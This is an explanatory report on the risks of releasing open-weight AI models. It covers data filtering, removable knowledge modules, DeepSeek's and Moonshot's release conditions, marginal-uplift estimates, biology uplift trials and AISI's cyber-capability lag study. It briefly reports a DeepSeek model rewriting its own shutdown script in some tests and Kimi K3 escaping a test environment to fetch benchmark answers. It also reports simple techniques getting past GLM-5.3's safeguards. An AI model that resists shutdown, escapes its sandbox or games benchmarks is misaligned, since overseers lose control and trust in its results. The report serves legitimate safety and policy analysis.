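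The team also tried teaching the models false biology, but this worked no better than filtering and often raised their scores on the dangerous questions. Filtering also doesn't seem to work for every kind of harm. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a few documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or comply with a harmful request.

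The models were also small, could not hold a conversation and were weaker than other open models of their size. The experiment is good evidence that filtering can keep specific facts out of a model, but a much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

### Removable modules

The strongest follow-up so far, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), addresses the question of size by testing filtering and two alternatives on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. Roland and several co-authors work at the company AE Studio, which carried out the research with Anthropic.

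Their own method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), adds a small group of weights to each layer of the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it predicts with both its general weights and the virology module, but the resulting corrections go mostly to the module. The researchers can later delete the module, which removes much of the model's knowledge of virology.

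In one experiment, researchers used GRAM, a modular training method, to train a model of 800 million weights with four modules, covering virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject almost as well as never training on that subject, and the removal held up well when the model was trained further on the deleted subject. An erasure method applied to a finished model did not hold up well, because it had only suppressed the knowledge. GRAM also beat filtering the training data when half of the text had no subject labels. This could be useful, since no developer can label trillions of words perfectly.

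Without the virology module, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size than smaller ones did, and additional training closed less of the gap. Filtering produced the same pattern. But the larger models still had more knowledge of the removed subject than the smaller ones. If the danger depends on what a model can do, a large model could lose more than a small one and still be more dangerous.

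For open releases, the main advantage of modules over filtering is lower cost. Anthropic points out that filtering produces one model with a fixed set of abilities, so a developer that also wants a version for vetted virologists must pay for a second training run. With GRAM, the developer could keep the complete model on its own servers and delete the sensitive modules from the copy it publishes. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition* promotes this use. The public copy would be roughly equivalent to a filtered model, so it could presumably still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a prompt.

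Dario Amodei cited this research as promising in Anthropic's July 2026 statement calling for mandatory testing. When the research came out, Anthropic had not used the method in its own products, and the researchers had not yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant that follows instructions.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of filtering

Moonshot has tried a similar approach on a model near the frontier. It introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, after removing cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning exercises. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test, which requires models to exploit real software flaws.

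| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, version without the cuts | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the unfiltered model would have scored 57 percentage points higher than Kimi K3, and filtering removed fewer than ten points of that gain. The released model still solves well over twice as many tasks as Kimi K3.

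This is probably because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming. To fix a bug, a programmer has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it behaves on unexpected input, write a small program to check, and try again when the first idea fails. Finding a flaw to exploit takes many of the same steps. Moonshot deliberately kept the model's general coding skill, and K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A developer could presumably reduce hacking ability much further by making the model worse at programming, but few customers would want such a model.

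Filtering is better suited to biology because biology depends so much on particular facts and laboratory techniques, which a model is unlikely to pick up from general text. Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among their modules, but they measured how well the model predicted text on the subject, and a model can predict that text poorly and still be able to find a flaw in a program.

Moonshot's comparison also covers the models only as released. It doesn't show how much hacking ability someone could restore with further training, which O'Brien and colleagues tested for biology.

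### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a twelve-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. It reaffirms the company's commitment to open weights but sets release conditions that can prevent its most capable models from being made available for download. After approving a model for its website and API, DeepSeek must give separate approval before publishing the weights.

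The policy covers four risks: large-scale cyberattacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers, and loss of control, in which an AI system pursues its own goals and escapes human direction. For each risk, DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed ones, so a model can be at the lowest level for manipulation and the highest for cyberattacks. The most detailed account of the conditions is in 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

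| Level | Ability in a given risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Red-line analysis, mitigation, tests without server-side safeguards, consideration of staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
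| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | Red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek is unwilling to reach. The company takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At L3, it must find that the risk remaining after mitigation is below the red line by some margin, and record why. For example, if the red line were the ability to guide a beginner through building a weapon, a model's repeated failure at several essential steps might be evidence of a margin.

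DeepSeek does not say how wide the margin must be. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that the company relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits and has not promised to publish its margin analyses in full. Relying on judgement is defensible because no one has a reliable unit for measuring a model's danger, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the decision. Outsiders will get a statement with each model that lists the risks assessed, summarises the test results and gives the reasons for release.

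If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Inviting outside experts is optional. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases.

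The most useful release condition may be testing without server-side safeguards, because those safeguards do not come with a download. Concordia AI had recently evaluated DeepSeek-V4-Pro at DeepSeek's request. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of Concordia's tests with filters active and in 40% without them. Testing only the hosted version would have greatly underestimated the problem. But switching off the filters does not remove the refusals trained into the weights, so a model might still do well on a test only because it declined to help.

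It is unclear whether the policy is still in force. The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), noticed on 4 December that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, a day after it was posted. Copies that readers saved are still circulating.

### How Moonshot's and Meta's conditions compare

Moonshot states a much narrower aim, which is to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). This aim does not cover biology, manipulation or loss of control, and "absolute frontier" could mean the best open model or the best model of any kind. Moonshot's figures are consistent with either meaning. The released K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek's open model, while the unfiltered version would have scored above it, and Moonshot says the released model is still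 behind the best closed ones.

If DeepSeek judged K3.1 Pro's cyber risk by this test alone, the released model would be at L1 and the unfiltered one at L2 or higher. Moonshot therefore did roughly what DeepSeek's policy encourages before DeepSeek wrote the policy down. DeepSeek's policy is more complete as written, but DeepSeek is not known to have held back a model under it.

Meta bases its release conditions on the harm a model could enable rather than on how the model ranks against others. Its Frontier AI Framework describes catastrophic scenarios and considers how much a model would help someone carry them out. In version 1.1, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) dates to July 2025, Meta commits not to release a model that would help significantly unless it can first reduce the risk to a moderate level. This is a better starting point than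 DeepSeek's, because a model doesn't become safe when a rival publishes a slightly stronger one. But Meta itself decides what counts as significant help.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* raised Meta from sixth to fourth place among AI companies and gave DeepSeek a failing grade. DeepSeek published its release policy five months later, so the grade does not reflect it.

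### Releasing a model in stages

DeepSeek's L2 conditions include considering a staged release, in which the developer gives more and more people access before making the weights public. Each stage can reveal problems that the previous one could not, while the developer can still stop the release.

The developer's staff can first test the model with its filters off and its refusals trained away. This shows what the model can do, at least as far as the testers know how to bring it out. Outside evaluators may then find what the staff overlooked or preferred not to see, especially if they can fine-tune the model themselves on secure computers.

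A hosted release exposes a model to many users, some with purposes that no tester thought of. The developer can read the logs, see which attempts at misuse succeed and withdraw the model if necessary. Some behaviour also appears only when a model has tools and a long task. Kimi K3, for instance, drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. But hosted access reveals little about modified versions, because users cannot change the weights. A patient attacker may also wait until the weights can be downloaded.

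The developer can next give the weights to selected hospitals, universities or software maintainers under contract. These recipients can report how the model behaves after they fine-tune it for real work, and defenders can start repairing the software flaws the model finds. This is also the first stage at which a recipient could leak the weights, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023. Once the weights are public, researchers will learn more about the model, but the developer can apply those findings only to its next model.

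Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its apps and API for twelve days before publishing the weights on 4 November. That is long enough to notice an obvious failure, but probably too short for outsiders to complete a serious study of biological or cyber risk. OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in full, though it was a far weaker model. A waiting period of any length is of little use if the developer has already promised a publication date and has not decided which findings would make it miss that date.

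### When another developer may publish anyway

One objection to voluntary conditions is that they bind only the developer that adopts them. An attacker who finds K3.1 Pro slightly worse at hacking can download V4.1-Flash, which scored higher on Moonshot's own test. Moonshot's filtering therefore took little away from attackers, but it did keep the company from publishing a model that scored 90.5%, against 85.7% for the strongest rival in its comparison of open models.

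A developer's decision to withhold a model matters most when few others could publish an equally capable one. Suppose each developer that reaches some dangerous ability has a 90% chance of holding back, independently of the others. The chance that all of them hold back is about 73% with three developers (0.9³) and about 53% with six (0.9⁶). With enough developers, at least one will almost certainly release such a model even if each is quite responsible, although each one that holds back may still delay the release.

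Developers influence one another's release decisions. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also said they will reduce the hacking ability of advanced models to limit the risks of open release, so restraint may be becoming normal among Chinese developers. But a single careless release makes it harder for the others to justify holding back.

DeepSeek's policy has this weakness built into its levels. If a rival publishes a model with dangerous biological abilities, that model becomes the new reference, and a DeepSeek model slightly below it moves from L2 to L1, where no red-line analysis is required. DeepSeek can argue that a second model of the same strength adds little danger. It also tells its assessors, in the policy, to record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution to risk. It would be safer to require a red-line analysis of any model above a fixed level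 of ability, whatever rivals have published.

Commercial pressure is the other difficulty. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. The Chinese government also allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Webster reasons that it could have stopped them and so presumably did not consider the risk unacceptable, though it has since proposed export controls on some AI technology. DeepSeek's competitors can therefore release comparable models even if DeepSeek withholds its own.

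A developer can also rewrite or withdraw its own policy. California's SB 53 makes this somewhat harder by requiring large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks. Where no such law applies, a company that abandons its release conditions mainly risks its reputation.

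## Marginal uplift: how much harm a release adds

DeepSeek's release levels and Meta's thresholds both depend on comparing what an attacker could do with a new model and without it. The difference is the release's marginal uplift. A model that explains how viruses copy themselves adds almost nothing to what an attacker could learn from textbooks and search engines, but one that could guide a beginner through making a virus might add a great deal.

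### Attempts, success and harm

Marginal uplift is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. Many researchers call this marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) argues that attending to it keeps restrictions proportional to the danger. For one kind of attack over a fixed period, expected harm has three parts:

expected harm = N × p × L

N is the number of attempts, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and L the average harm when one does. Writing 1 for the world with the release and 0 for the world without it,

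marginal uplift = (N₁ × p₁ × L₁) − (N₀ × p₀ × L₀)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 groups would try a certain attack over a decade, each with a 1% chance of success, and that a success would kill 10,000 people. The expected harm is 2,000 deaths. If a release raised the chance of success to 1.5%, the expected harm would rise to 3,000 deaths. If the release also encouraged four more groups to try, the expected harm would be 3,600 deaths, a marginal uplift of 1,600. That is more than the higher chance of success (1,000) and the extra attempts (400) would add separately, because the four new groups would also have the higher chance of success.

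Nearly all the experiments measure p or something close to it. No trial can measure N, because it depends on how many malicious people would try. L might rise if a model helped a skilled group design something more harmful, but a trial with beginners would not detect that. The added harm could also be negative, because hospitals and vaccine developers can use the same model.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) advises stating the increase in harm in absolute terms, because a five per cent rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a five per cent rise in shark attack deaths.

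### Six steps applied to one threat

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a six-step method adapted from threat modelling in computer security. The table applies the method to a lone person with little laboratory training who tries to make a known virus.

| Step | What the analyst has to settle | For the lone beginner |
|---|---|---|
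| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with which resources | One person with modest savings and no trained accomplices |
| 2. Existing risk | How likely the harm is without open models | How far this person would get with search engines, papers and videos |
| 3. Existing defences | What already stands in the way | Laws against biological weapons, hard-to-get materials, the need for equipment and practised hands |
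| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add | Whether similar people get further in a laboratory with a model than without one |
| 5. Ease of new defences | How society could respond | Whether suppliers and health agencies could tighten checks or react faster, perhaps with AI |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What would change the answer | Better models, more skilful users, a helper with training |

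Many analyses do not show how much risk open models add. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse and judged six of them incomplete. One of the six, a 2023 paper by Gopal and colleagues on pandemic agents, identified a threat but did not establish the existing risk or show what open models added to it. An open model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so could the internet. Kapoor and colleagues considered such studies insufficient on their own to show added risk, but did not call them wrong. Stanford HAI observed that without a shared method, researchers "can end up talking past each other".

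The method's results do not always support openness. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk, because anyone can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person. They rated the risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, but they were judging the models of early 2024. They also concede that the method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

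*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes first estimating the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimating how much the models add. The second step is often the harder one. Few biological attacks have occurred, so estimates of their risk rely mostly on expert judgement.

### NTIA's case for monitoring

The idea had its greatest influence on American policy through NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report President Biden had requested by executive order. Most commenters on the subject, from Meta to civil-society groups, wanted the agency to focus on marginal risk. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open-weight models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and greater than the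 risk from weights already in circulation.

NTIA concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It stated that no existing model, open or closed, offered uplift on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons beyond what the internet already provided. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and restrict access to models if the risks came to outweigh the benefits. Closed models would give early warning of the risks, because open models were likely to match them within months or years.

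The report acknowledged two weaknesses in this plan. The government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks, and the evidence that would justify a restriction might appear only after a model's release, too late for the restriction to achieve much. NTIA also warned against reading its test as permission to publish an unsafe model just because equally unsafe ones already existed, although its third condition comes close to supporting that argument.

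In July 2025, six months after President Trump revoked Biden's order, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable American framework specifically for open weights. A White House adviser was then promoting American leadership in them. The classified federal test of 2026 does not cover biology, and the August version of its framework excluded open models. NTIA had advised the federal government to monitor open weights but not restrict them, so the government has followed the advice against restriction more closely than the advice to monitor.

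Within a year, decisions by two AI companies cast doubt on NTIA's factual premise. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before determining whether the model had crossed the company's danger threshold. OpenAI soon treated its ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology, its label for models that could give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

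### How small steps add up

Suppose an attacker using only the internet has a 1% chance of success per attempt. Five developers then publish models one after another, and each model raises that chance by half a percentage point.

| Strongest model available | Chance of success | Added over the previous release | Added over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | | |
| First | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
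| Second | 2.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Third | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Fourth | 3.0% | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |
| Fifth | 3.5% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |

Suppose a group trying to cause harm has a 1% chance of success, and five successive releases each add half a percentage point, raising it to 3.5%. Each developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but together the releases more than triple the chance of success. If 20 groups try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 18% to 51%. A rule that forbade any release from adding more than one percentage point over existing models would allow all five. If the rule instead measured the increase from the original 1%, it would block the third release.

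*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this problem and finds that developers are inconsistent about which kind of baseline they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) singles out open weights and calls comparing each release with the previous one a "slippery slope". According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most mature safety-critical industries judge their systems against set criteria and a stable baseline.

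*Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post, makes a more combative version of the objection. It gives the example of a virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The existence of other careless laboratories would hardly excuse it. One reader replied that, with three to ten leading AI developers, a single developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. The post's author disagreed, and the arithmetic supports the author. If three developers each had an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 99.2%. Without one of the developers, it would still be 96%, so each could claim to add only about three percentage points.

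A developer deciding alone about the fifth release can still reasonably ask what that release changes, because withholding it would leave the chance at 3.0%. A legislature, however, can make a rule for all future releases. If it acts after the second, it cannot undo the first two, but it can compare the chance of 2.0% if it blocks the remaining three with 3.5% if it allows them. Much of the disagreement over marginal uplift comes from applying the developer's comparison to the legislature's decision.

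### Which baseline to use

Even a single release can pass or fail depending on what the analyst compares it with. The next table shows this for the fifth model from the example, which has a 3.5% chance of success, using a limit of one added percentage point. The figures for closed models are also invented.

| Baseline | Chance of success with it | Uplift from the fifth model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
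| Internet search | 1.0% | 2.5 points | Withhold |
| Best existing open model | 3.0% | 0.5 points | Publish |
| Best closed model, safeguards working | 2.0% | 1.5 points | Withhold |
| Best closed model, safeguards defeated | 4.5% | None | Publish |

Internet search is the right baseline for asking how much danger AI has added in total. Existing open models suit the narrower question of how much one more release adds. Closed models are the hardest baseline to use, because the answer depends on how well their safeguards hold against a particular user. Someone skilled at getting around those safeguards may gain nothing from an open release that would help a beginner considerably.

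Companies' policies differ on this too. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. Microsoft's framework took into account the open-weight models already available. Amazon's referred to public research and existing tools such as internet search. Meta's reserved its "critical" level for cases in which a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". Read literally, that test would place neither of two equally dangerous models published in the same week at the "critical" level, since the catastrophe could happen with either one alone.

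Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks allowed the companies to relax their safeguards if a rival released a comparable model with weaker ones. OpenAI promised to remain more protective than the rival and to announce any such change. A dangerous open release could therefore also lead to weaker safeguards on closed models. Comparing two models' test scores would not measure this added harm.

Williams and colleagues question the usual defence of comparing a model with its rivals, which is that an attacker who is refused one model will use another. They point out that this holds only if attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They doubt the first two conditions, and think the third is unlikely because models have different strengths. They add that an aircraft manufacturer would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures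 by pointing out that a competitor's aircraft had killed more people.

### Trials in biology

Early experiments mostly tested whether a chatbot helped people find information or write plans. Kapoor and colleagues cite two from 2024, by Mouton and colleagues and by Patwardhan and colleagues, which found that chatbots gave no significant advantage over the internet in getting information needed for a biological attack. Those results were consistent with NTIA's conclusion that summer. They are now outdated because the experiments used much weaker models and did not test anyone in a laboratory.

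In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic ran extended trials with beginners for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and saw notable uplift on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). This contributed to the stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. But earlier uplift studies were often very small, with as few as eight to ten participants, so a couple of unusually able people could have changed the results.

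The largest public laboratory trial so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone with harmless materials on five tasks that stood in for the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

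| Outcome | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five without it, which is no evidence of uplift. The difference in growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among those who attended nearly every session. People with AI also got at least slightly further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a slight hindrance, no effect and a substantial benefit, although a benefit is the most likely.

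The participants' experience helps explain the modest result. Models gave useful instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Laboratory biology involves a lot of manual work, which video may teach better than text. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model.

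With work done on a computer, the same generation of models helped far more. Zhang and colleagues gave beginners eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with AI and without it, while 47 with technical backgrounds did longer programming tasks, usually one each. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. The headline figure, "4.16× more accurate", is a ratio of odds. On a test of practical virology problems, beginners with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for those without it and 22.2% for experts who had only the internet.

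AI gave no advantage on one of the eight sets, a virology design task for which the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. The group without AI scored 58%, and the group with AI scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI had little left to add once participants had the paper. If so, uplift depends heavily on whether an attacker already knows what to read, which is another reason to specify the baseline.

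The two studies are compatible. AI greatly improved beginners' answers to hard questions and may have slightly improved their laboratory work, so knowledge appears to be only one of the obstacles. Because both studies compared closed models with no AI, they provide some evidence about the first row of the baseline table and very little about the second. The laboratory trial, with the classifiers off, does resemble using an open model of the same ability. Today's best open-weight models are well ahead of those the participants used. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observed in November that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with existing tools and closed models.

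### OpenAI's estimate for gpt-oss

OpenAI attempted such a comparison before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers had usually reported only how often an open model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, instead made private versions of the model that were as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker had technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but not the means to train such a model from scratch.

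OpenAI compared the biology version of its altered gpt-oss with one closed model and several open ones. The closed model was OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level. The altered gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and worse on the others, and the two performed about equally on outside tests from the non-profit SecureBio. The open models came from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The altered gpt-oss was generally more capable than these, and it beat DeepSeek's R1 by roughly three to five points on SecureBio's tests. But on most of the internal tests, at least one existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. The altered version still fell well short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, the altered model also remained below o3.

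Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model. Their test examined what an attacker could turn the model into, which made it much more informative than a count of refusals.

Some of the study's choices made gpt-oss look safer and others made it look more dangerous. The study compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that complied with every request, to represent what a user could get after defeating o3's safeguards. This made gpt-oss look safer, because it would have added more for a beginner who could not get past o3's refusals. Two other choices made gpt-oss look more dangerous. The study did not compare it with ChatGPT Agent, a stronger closed model that OpenAI had by then. It also did not give rival open models the same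 extra training, so it probably overstated the gap between gpt-oss and its rivals.

They also measured test scores, which are at best a rough guide to p and give no information about N or L. Each developer in the five-release example could likewise report a small addition over existing open models.

### Rare events, ageing results and the burden of proof

One objection to relying on trials is that they are far too small to detect the changes that matter most. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each of two groups, for a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference, is

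n ≈ 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Detecting a rise in the success rate from 1% to 1.5% would take about 7,700 people in each group, a hundred times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Even a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks would have had only a 36% chance of reaching statistical significance in their trial, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. Yet if a successful attack killed a million people, a rise of half a percentage point would add 5,000 expected deaths per attempt. A trial also measures average effects, while an attack needs only one unusually capable person who succeeds because of the model.

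Researchers can partly get round this by measuring intermediate steps, which people complete much more often. If a project has five independent steps and a beginner has a 40% chance at each, the chance of finishing is about 1%. Raising each chance to 50% would bring it to about 3%, and a trial of ordinary size could detect that improvement by pooling results across the steps. This approach relies on an assumption about how the steps combine. A model might help with four of them and leave the fifth as hard as before, and the final chance would then rise less.

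Results also age quickly, because both models and users improve. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 on models from the previous summer, and they warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the beginners using them, so the beginners were not getting all the help the models could give. A model's uplift can therefore grow after release as users learn to get more from it, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends setting triggers for a new evaluation.

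Old results remain useful, although a null result may not hold for newer models. The laboratory trial identified obstacles, such as wrong DNA sequences, and later studies can test whether newer models still make those mistakes. A series of comparable trials would also show how quickly uplift is growing, which matters more for policy than any single figure.

The remaining dispute is over who has to prove what. GitHub argued in comments to NTIA that the available evidence of marginal risk did not support government restrictions, and NTIA largely agreed. Özcan and colleagues reply that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. Zhang and colleagues would require governments and developers either to show that models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or to adopt much stronger safeguards before making the models widely accessible.

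Whether Hong and colleagues' estimate justifies a restriction depends on who has the burden of proof. The range includes no effect, so it does not justify a restriction if a regulator must prove uplift, but it also reaches 2.62, so it does not justify a release if the developer must prove safety. Defenders of open models can fairly object that nobody can prove a general-purpose tool harmless, and that a strict demand for proof would also block models that would have helped medicine and research. But the demand can vary with the worst plausible misuse of each model. If that is fraud or spam, a government can wait for evidence of harm and then respond. If it is an epidemic, a great many people could die while the government waits, so it is more reasonable to expect the developer to produce evidence of safety first.

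## The lag behind closed models, and whether attackers or defenders gain more

Open-weight models usually match the best closed models some months after the closed models are released. Software companies, banks and hospitals can use this lag to prepare if they have access to the closed models. Once the lag ends, attackers can run an equally capable model without filters or monitoring.

### Using the lag to prepare

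In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's paper *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) entirely by itself. Anthropic at first gave it only to trusted security teams, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and those teams found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within five months, the Chinese company Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3, which can also build complete exploits.

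In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never got past those of the Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in this result. But the exact figures matter little, because GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model and anyone can remove its safeguards.

Defenders get less time than the lag suggests, because they have to find each flaw and write a fix, and then users have to install it. In July, the Linux kernel project disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) links the disclosures to AI tools, though nobody had confirmed this. Affected machines stay exposed until their owners install the fixes. On the other hand, closed developers have their models for some time before releasing them, and they can lengthen defenders'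 head start by giving them early access, as Anthropic did.

### AISI's study of July 2026

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published its first measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. One of its two kinds of test consisted of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a software flaw, attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited people with one to three years of it, 19 needed three to ten years, and eight needed more than ten. Models had five attempts at each task.

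The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models that had done about as well.

| | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) |
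|---|---|---|
| Match on the narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Result on the simulated network | As far as Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | Not as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of a full network attempt | $46, against $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $1.19, against $85 |
| Cost per narrow task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

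AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. Its internal tests of models from January to September 2025 had put the lag at six to ten months. The new estimate applies to GLM-5.2, the better of the two open models. V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on the network test, because it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not the best closed model at hacking when it was released.

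AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks because it has only a few networks. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not sustain such a long plan. If the problem was sustaining the plan, better software around the model might help without training a new one.

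At advertised prices, $1,000 would pay for 11 full attempts with Opus 4.6, 21 with GLM-5.2 and 840 with V4-Pro. Cheap attempts help an attacker only if the model sometimes succeeds, and V4-Pro did poorly on the network. But an attacker could afford to try many targets with V4-Pro on simpler tasks that it can do reliably.

The study covered only cyber abilities, and its test networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. V4-Pro refused a few tasks but did them when asked again. AISI also warned that the closed models it used for comparison came out before Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and that nobody could yet say whether open models would follow as quickly.

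### From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

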